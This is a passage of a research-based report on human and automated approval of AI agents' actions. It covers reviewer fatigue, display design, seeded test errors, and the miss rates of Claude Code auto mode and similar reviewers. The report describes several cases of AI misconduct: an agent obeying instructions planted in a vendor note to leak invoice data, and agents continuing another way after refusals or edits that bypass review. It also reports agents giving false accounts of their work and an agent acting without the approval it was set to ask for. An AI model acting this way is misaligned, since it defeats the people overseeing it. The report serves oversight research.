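The participants also had different jobs. Yan's only had to judge the agent's requests, whereas Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish, and each approval prompt delayed it. Yan's participants could compare a plain sentence about a lounge pass with a short list of tasks, while the testers had to recognise danger in a command. The way a request is displayed may itself affect decisions, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four displays across 960 approval decisions.

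Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed. For a clerk who approves invoices, 60% is probably optimistic. Her requests are in plain language and reviewing them is her main job, as in Yan's study, but only 1 in 200 is bad and the queue may run to hundreds. Both experiments are artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the wider field for relying on such verification tasks and knowing little about how people oversee AI at work.

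### Checks that miss the fault

People can also check an agent's work and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The participants reviewed finished code rather than approving an action, but a clerk faces a similar problem when an incorrect invoice passes every automatic test.

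Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, so inattention was not the main reason for the misses. Many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases the participant only reran the supplied example, asked the agent to "check" its code, or made a similarly general check. In 40 cases the checks addressed a specific risk in the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread that evidence in 5 cases and did not complete the repair in 4. They fixed the remaining 26 defects, plus 2 more that they found by reading and editing the code.

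In one task, the agent wrote a program to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have noticed it, because the balance would not have been zero. The invoice clerk has the same difficulty if the agent overlooks a credit note, because the invoice may still match its purchase order perfectly.

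Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying missed defects. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and pulse with a watch, but neither measure reliably separated success from failure. The time spent on a task did separate them, at 10.8 minutes when participants dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

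A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak. The overall 39% depends heavily on the choice of defects, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

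### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Machines take over routine work and leave people to step in when something goes wrong. But people who no longer do the routine work get out of practice and lose track of what the machine is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

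Mitchell and colleagues argue that a good approver has to know the work, keep track of the agent's progress and judge its proposals critically, and that relying on agents weakens all of these abilities. A clerk who has only ever approved an agent's invoice matches may never learn what ten years of matching by hand teaches, such as what each supplier usually charges. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers quickly approve anything that reads smoothly, training may favour smooth summaries, which encourage even less scrutiny.

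Some evidence suggests that more skilled people catch more errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. There is less evidence that people lose skill by overseeing agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new measurements, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to write or program, including an early study of brain activity during essay writing. A direct test would follow approvers for months and measure how many known errors they catch.

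Reviewers may get worse when they never learn how their decisions turned out, and a firm can change this by telling them. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, and the improvement held after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. They made extra checks in about 91% of cases in both rounds, so they were checking better rather than more often. However, both rounds took place in one session, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. The results show that feedback can improve reviewers' checking, but not whether the improvement would last for years.

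Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for someone to assess, whereas an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan that is still changing. That makes adaptation harder, though not impossible. Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and retraining, which all depend on people being able to maintain their skills. A firm could have its clerks match a few invoices by hand each week before researchers settle the question.

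### Fatigue and the length of the queue

If reviewers tire, a firm may stop more harm by asking them to review less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a simple formula for r, the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − 25)).

Load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far. She catches every harmful action in her first 25 requests. Her catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at that level afterward.

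Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, 10 of them harmful and spread evenly through the queue. If one reviewer sees all 200, her reliability is 100% for the first 25, averages 59% over the next 40 and is 20% for the remaining 135. The overall average is about 38%, so she catches about 3.8 of the 10 harmful actions. If software instead sends her only the 40 riskiest actions, and these include 8 of the harmful ones, her reliability averages 94% and she catches about 7.5. The other two harmful actions go ahead without review, but the total number that get through falls from 6.2 to 2.5.

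The benefit depends on how well the software picks out harmful actions. Forty actions chosen at random would contain only 2 harmful ones on average. If the software finds 4 of the 10 harmful actions, the two arrangements do about equally well, so it has to find at least 5 for the shorter queue to be clearly better.

Turan assumed this curve and did not measure it. He also tried capacities of 10 and 50 requests instead of 25, and in each case sending everything to the reviewer was worse than the best setting. But he assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is far from what Anthropic found. If the reviewer instead catches 17% of harmful actions in her first 50 requests and 5% after that, she catches about 0.8 of the 10 when she sees everything and 1.4 when she sees the riskiest 40. She still catches more with the shorter queue, but she misses most of the harmful actions either way. If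 her reliability does not fall at all, she catches more with the longer queue, because it includes the 2 harmful actions that the software overlooked.

A firm could also divide the queue among several reviewers. Under the same formula, five reviewers with 40 requests each would catch 9.4 of the 10 harmful actions, and the total number of reviews would still be 200. The formula has no term for rest, so it cannot be used to predict whether one reviewer could do as well with breaks.

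### How a firm can measure its own approvers

Since d varies so much between settings, a firm should measure its own by adding known errors to the approval queue. Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. Software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

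For invoices, the firm could start with its own past errors, such as duplicates, wrong amounts and unexplained changes of bank account, and alter the details so that nobody recognises them. The seeded invoices should look like any other request and arrive at random times, and the payment software must cancel them even if the clerk approves them. The firm should also choose cases with a clear right answer, because a test built on disputed cases would partly measure differences of opinion. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 agent actions, and the three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

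A useful estimate of a clerk's refusal rate takes weeks to collect. If she refuses 60 of 100 seeded invoices, her true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With only 30 seeded invoices, the range would be about 42% to 78%. At two a day, she needs ten working weeks to see 100. The cost is small, since 100 reviews of 90 seconds take two and a half hours, or $100 of her time at $40 an hour. The firm can also record how many requests came before each seeded invoice to find out whether its clerks tire and where to limit the queue.

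Seeding may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary displays. When they mixed in extra displays that always had a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and raised hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. A clerk who sees only duplicates among the seeded invoices may therefore get better at finding duplicates but not at noticing a changed bank account.

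Seeding can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. If 5 in 1,000 real invoices are bad and the firm adds 20 seeded bad ones to every 1,000, bad invoices become about five times as common, which may make the clerk more alert. If so, the measured rate applies only while the seeding continues. Seeding is also not always the best way to raise detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

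Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an approver who misses a test case should get a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the results to judge performance. A clerk who fears a bad score can refuse anything slightly unusual, which would raise her score on the seeded invoices but delay genuine ones. The firm therefore also has to count the harmless invoices she refuses. If she refused 5 in 100 of these instead of the 1 in 100 assumed earlier, each review would cost $4 instead of $2.

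## What an approver needs to see

Even a rested and attentive clerk will approve a harmful request if nothing on her screen shows the harm. Suppose a firm tells an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the clerk approves and the auditor receives data the firm wanted to withhold.

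*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the source of this example, distinguishes local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself, while a cumulative violation is visible only when someone connects the request with earlier steps.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Reading more carefully would not have helped the clerk, because an obedient agent's request would have looked identical. That agent would have put the totals in report.csv and asked to send it to the same auditor. If a clerk who sees only the request approves 90% of the legitimate ones, she will approve about 90% of the harmful ones too. To tell them apart, she needs to know the original restriction and where the file's contents came from.

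Small disclosures that are each acceptable can together exceed what a user agreed to share. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local Allow, Global Deny* by giving a calendar task to an agent running on a small open model. The agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made little difference (20 of 60), because no single action looked wrong. A guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

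A running total would also help an approver. A request to pay $9,500 looks different if the screen shows that it is the eighth payment to the same account today and brings the total to $76,000.

Some violations do not show up even in the complete history of a task. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why she is busy. It offers one free slot if her other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and a different slot if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is harmless by itself. The violation is that the choice depends on the secret, which nobody can see without comparing two runs. When nine language models judged such cases step by step, eight never flagged a violation. When shown both runs, eight of the nine flagged one in all 30 trials, and the ninth in 17. An approval screen for a single task cannot reveal such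 violations, so a firm has to look for them by comparing many of the agent's past decisions.

### Four displays of the same requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment on how much the display matters. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four displays to decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Display | What it shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
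|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | Also the precise contents of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's original instructions and all earlier events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the full log, arranged around the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

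Most of the improvement came from showing approvers more information. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, nearly three-quarters of the total fall. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 people per display. But the full log added both the user's restriction and the history of events, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The restriction alone may account for much of the drop, since the first two displays left it out and approvers who saw them could not have enforced it.

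The gain from better arrangement is less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the consequence display and 39 of 120 with the full log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimated that the display changed the approval rate by −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The arrangement probably helps, but it may have no effect. Participants also decided about five seconds faster with the consequence display than with the full log.

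The small fall in approvals of legitimate requests, from 110 of 120 to 103, could be chance. If it is real, it matters more than its size suggests, because most requests at work are legitimate. Suppose the invoice firm, with 5 bad invoices in 1,000, replaced the plain prompt with the consequence display and its clerks behaved like these volunteers. They would stop about 1.5 more bad invoices a day and wrongly refuse about 58 more good ones. At $50 per wrong refusal and $40 an hour for the extra reading, the change would cost about $3,100 a day. It would save $7,700 a day in bad payments if each costs $5,000, but the firm would lose money overall if each costs less than about $2,000.

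A real clerk would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, because harmful ones would be far rarer than in this experiment and her queue would be much longer.

### How the consequence display works

The display applies four design principles:

1. It restates the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the clerk does not have to remember it.
2. It shows the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a record that software keeps, rather than from the agent's description, and the software checks again if they change after the review.
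3. It states the combined consequence. Directly above the buttons, the clerk reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.
4. It makes every claim checkable. The clerk can open the events behind the statement, and if part of the record is missing, the screen says so.

The consequence display differs from the log mainly in the third principle. The log also records that the agent selected raw rows, but the reader has to find that entry and connect it to report.csv. The display shows the connection without labelling the transfer a violation, so the clerk still makes that judgement.

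Participants still approved 22 of the 80 cumulative violations they saw with this display, compared with 29 of 80 with the log. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each display. If raw invoice rows pass through a spreadsheet, a chart and a slide deck before they reach the auditor, one sentence may not be enough to explain why the slides are a problem. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for such cases, but have not tested either.

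Refusals can also be too narrow. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new method respected his refusals. The researchers recommend letting approvers choose whether to refuse one action or rule out the whole approach. In the auditor example, a clerk who refuses to send report.csv probably also wants to stop the agent from pasting the same rows into an email.

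### Commands that hide their effects

Programmers often have to approve commands whose effects they cannot see, as in 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some commands were too long to follow. To replace a single word in a file, one agent wrote a script with its own error handling and checks, and asked the user to approve all of it. Short commands can be just as unclear. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. A standard command to build a program can also run code hidden in a component that someone else wrote, which might read the user's access keys.

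The reports came mostly from public bug trackers, social media and forums, so they cannot show how often such prompts cause harm, but they show why a prompt should not rely on the agent's own account. In cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported no problems right after it erased a file.

Researchers built a file system that shows a command's effects instead of the command itself. It runs the command but holds back the changes, lists the files that were created, altered or deleted, and lets the agent or the user undo them. They tried it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In 8, the agent saw the list, recognised the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as normal. For example, it saw that a script had deleted the source files after copying them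 elsewhere, and treated this as an ordinary part of releasing software.

In those three cases, the user could still have rejected the changes before they became permanent, but the experiment did not test whether real users would notice. A list of effects helps only if the reader knows which effects the task should have.

This method also needs actions that software can hold back until someone approves them. An accounts department could let an agent prepare a batch of payments and supplier changes as drafts, then show the clerk which records would change and how much money would leave each account. Confidential data can't be held back once the agent has read it, so approval has to come before the agent reads it.

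### Detail competes with attention

More detail takes longer to read. At the median times in the display experiment, one person would need about 4.5 hours to review 1,000 requests with the plain prompt, 10.7 hours with the full log and 9.2 hours with the consequence display. A firm that showed its only clerk the full log for every invoice would give her more than a day's work each day, and approval fatigue would probably remove much of the benefit of the extra detail.

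People already limit how much they read. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. To save time, 32% check the file named in the request, but that check would have revealed nothing about report.csv. Many agents also display their reasoning, but 42% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of it because they are short of time, tired or given too much information.

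The same people want more information. About 58% asked for lasting records of what the agent did, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. These wishes are compatible if the record is available to anyone who needs it and the prompt shows only what bears on the decision. The researchers recommend making important actions easier to find, and stating in the prompt whether the user can undo the action and how. A clerk could then spend ten seconds reviewing a draft and two minutes reviewing a payment she cannot reverse.

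### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

A shorter and clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked an agent that looks things up and completes tasks on the web.

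The first study used the agent's existing display, which lists every step with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

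The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But the participants' explanations point to a real weakness of the flowchart. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

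For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the higher accuracy came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct answers.

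But when participants missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All of these estimates are rough because there were so few participants, and the interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero. The gain in speed could also be due to chance.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside requirements in the new display misled participants. The researchers had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. Participants who relied on the marks were therefore trusting the agent's claims, which the marks made more convincing.

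### A summary is one more thing to trust

The consequence display avoids this fault because its facts come from software that records what the agent did, but that software can also be wrong. In a separate test with 120 violations, it raised an alert for 107, missed 7 and reported too little evidence to decide the other 6. It caught 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones, which are where a clerk most needs help. With only part of the record of the agent's actions, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Participants in the display experiment saw only correct consequence statements.

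Translating technical requests into plain language introduces errors too. Yan built a program in which a language model reads a tool's description and labels its possible consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop the program, it agreed with human labellers on the main consequence for 90% of the tools, but on the full set of consequences for only 69%. If the program misses a consequence, the approver may miss it too, since a clerk who reads only that a tool "sends a message" has no reason to suspect that it also deletes the original. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the program might do better on ordinary ones.

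People tend to accept such simplifications. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and users take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Approvers could come to rely on a consequence statement in the same way, especially if it has been right for months.

An agent set to ask for approval can still act without asking. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created a draft email without asking them. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their original request, and they found no way to turn this behaviour off except by blocking the tool. The products may have changed since, but a firm should check that its approval gates produce a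 prompt before it improves the prompt's wording.

When a firm adds known errors to the approval queue to test its approvers, it can test its summaries too by giving some of those errors a wrong or incomplete consequence statement, with the correct evidence one click away. If clerks approve most of these, they are relying on the summary alone, and the check is only as reliable as the software that writes the summary.

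## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

An automated reviewer does not get tired, so it could take over the routine approvals that people handle badly. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Many harmful actions are less obvious, and independent tests of those have produced much worse results.

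### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode so that most actions never reach the reviewer. Unless the user has already written a rule that settles the matter, each tool call goes through these steps:

1. Software allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect those later in version control, which keeps earlier versions.
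3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, a model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the slower check blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

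The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results tools return. An agent might write that the user had already agreed to a deletion, and a reviewer that read this might approve the deletion because of it. Tool results can contain planted instructions, such as a hidden line in an invoice. If that line led an agent to change a supplier's bank details, the reviewer would see a change that the user had not requested and could block it without reading the invoice.

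Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. It did worse on cases of overreach when it also read the explanations and results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Because tool results are withheld from the reviewer, it cannot tell whether an agent that asks to cancel job "abc123" looked up that ID or invented it. Later versions give the reviewer a few facts from other software, such as whether there are unsaved changes to code before a command that could discard them.

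### Why most misses were errors about consent

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for both stages. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the fast filter had a false alarm rate of 8.5%. The slower check cut this to 0.4%, or about 40 actions, but also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. On 52 real cases of overreach, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages.

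The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The test therefore excludes overreach that went unnoticed, which may also be harder for a model to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code. That request does not cover a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Similarly, an accounts manager who tells an agent to "sort out the Acme account" has not agreed to pay an invoice that the firm disputes, but a reviewer might read the instruction that way. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version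 whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The product now has stricter rules about consent. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough without the branch name, and an approval normally covers one action. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". But the reviewer looks for these limits in the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

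### The comparison of flagged sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode.

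Users chose their own mode, so this is not a randomised test. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where an error does serious harm, however well people review it.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones, the published rates would imply 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Auto mode would then have more seriously harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. These counts are invented, but the article gives no real ones that would rule this out. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

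Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack auto mode. After Anthropic fixed weaknesses that one firm found, the miss rate on that firm's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation, planted instructions failed in all 720 attempts. Willison would like more independent confirmation of that result.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. In a typical request, the user says only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The test system also contains similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone.

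Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of 111 authorised actions, a false alarm rate of 19.8%.

Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the reviewer. When agents could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, they often edited the project's list of files instead, and auto mode allows edits inside the project without review. These edits made up 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions. The reviewer missed 64 of the other 91 (70.3%) and blocked 32% of the authorised actions it checked.

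These rates are far above Anthropic's 17%, but Ji and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench is designed to put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The automated reviewers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

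Of the 143 unauthorised actions in this study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. Many of the "misses" were failures to enforce a rule that nobody had given the reviewer. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, which is hard to reconcile with these 132 cases.

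Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. They gave the reviewers the same actions again:

| Product | Unauthorised actions | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
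| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures are rough, because its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions with the original requests. But the improvement is large in all three products. Stating the limits also changed what the agents did, and none of them proposed an unauthorised action when they redid all 128 tasks with the added sentence.

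Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not have this effect. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the slower stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A manager who writes her own limits will forget some, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or incorrect limits. For an invoice agent, useful limits might cover which suppliers it may pay, which account it may use, and how it should handle disputed invoices.

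### Errors that remain when the limits are clear

A reviewer that has been given the limits may still lack the information to tell what an action will affect. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues ran the same test procedure with several models. Reviewers that had the limits but could not read tool results missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, while reviewers that had both missed 4%. Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer to keep out planted instructions, and Yang and colleagues did not test how such instructions would affect a reviewer that read them.

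Reviewers also sometimes flag missing permission and approve the action anyway. The Codex reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 30 medium-risk actions a low rating for authorisation but still approved 16 of them. Its reasons for 15 of those approvals mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A firm that wants binding limits cannot let the reviewer weigh them against convenience.

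In other cases the user clearly approved an action that had a hidden effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a specific program. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, but the program also overwrote a source file with a comment. Running the program first in an isolated copy of the system would have revealed the damage.

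At the invoice firm, 5 in 1,000 invoices are bad. With Anthropic's error rates, the reviewer would let through about one bad invoice a day and block four good ones. With AmPermBench's rates, it would let through four bad ones and block nearly 200 good ones. Both sets of rates come from programming work, so the firm would have to measure the reviewer's error rates on its own invoices.

### How widely firms can now use automated review

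Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a trial for Team customers on 24 March. It became generally available on 10 July. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, while enterprise customers still had to opt in.

By November, automated review was also the default for enterprise customers in interactive sessions with recent versions of the software. Administrators can switch it off. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval. Unattended runs do too, and in those the software denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it. Anthropic (2026) also made automated review the default for the built-in tools of new agents that developers create with the setup assistant for its Managed Agents service.

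In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, an agent can act freely within a restricted area called a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same as under manual approval, and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox and asked to take the other 720 outside it. The reviewer approved 713 requests and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

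The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, which seems to contradict the 93% miss rate that Yang and colleagues found for Codex. The products had changed between the tests, and the tests also involved different kinds of action. OpenAI's cases involved sending data out, weakening security or doing something irreversible, so the action itself looked dangerous. In AmPermBench, most unauthorised actions are ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. Payments are closer to the AmPermBench cases, since a transfer to the wrong supplier looks just like a transfer to the right one.

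### Whether people should leave routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he compared human reviewers to a new emergency room nurse, who responds to every alarm at first but, after weeks of false ones, responds less reliably and eventually misses a real emergency. He expects people who approve agents' actions to become less reliable in the same way.

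Asking for approval routinely could even make a system less safe than asking less often. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, or write rules so broad that they allow any command beginning with "python". A firm may then believe that people are checking its agents when those people have turned the checks off.

This argument applies to frequent requests that are nearly all harmless. It hardly applies to a change of bank details, which a clerk sees twice a week and has time to investigate. Amazon itself keeps people in some decisions. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon had senior engineers review AI-assisted changes after outages that internal documents linked partly to such changes. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed an agent's bad advice. AWS, its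 cloud division, also recommends that a person approve code before it reaches live systems.

The main argument for keeping human approvers is that a model can look for permission but cannot grant it. If a request does not say whose files the agent may delete, the manager who owns the files can decide. A model can only guess what she would have decided, and the 132 actions that broke unstated rules show how often it may need to guess. A more capable model might guess better, but it would still have no authority over the files. Some human approvers also lack that authority, such as a junior developer who clicks "yes" to deleting a colleague's work.

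A model also cannot be held accountable for a decision. Brandwine points out that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail, and agents do not. He proposes keeping a person responsible without requiring her to approve every step. At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it is responsible if it causes an outage. IBM warns that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". For example, a firm could blame a clerk for one bad payment among hundreds that it gave her seconds to check. For routine payments, the person who set the agent's limits can therefore be responsible. But when a firm closes a customer's account, the customer may need someone who can hear her objection and change the decision.

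Critics also worry that a reviewer will repeat the agent's mistakes. In the versions that Yang and colleagues tested, Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs, while Claude Code and Codex each used two models from the same company. With the program that replaced a source file, the agent and the reviewer both took the command at face value. None of these studies measures how often the two fail together because their models are alike. A person may also miss what the automated reviewer misses, since Anthropic's testers approved nearly all the dangerous commands that its reviewer let through.

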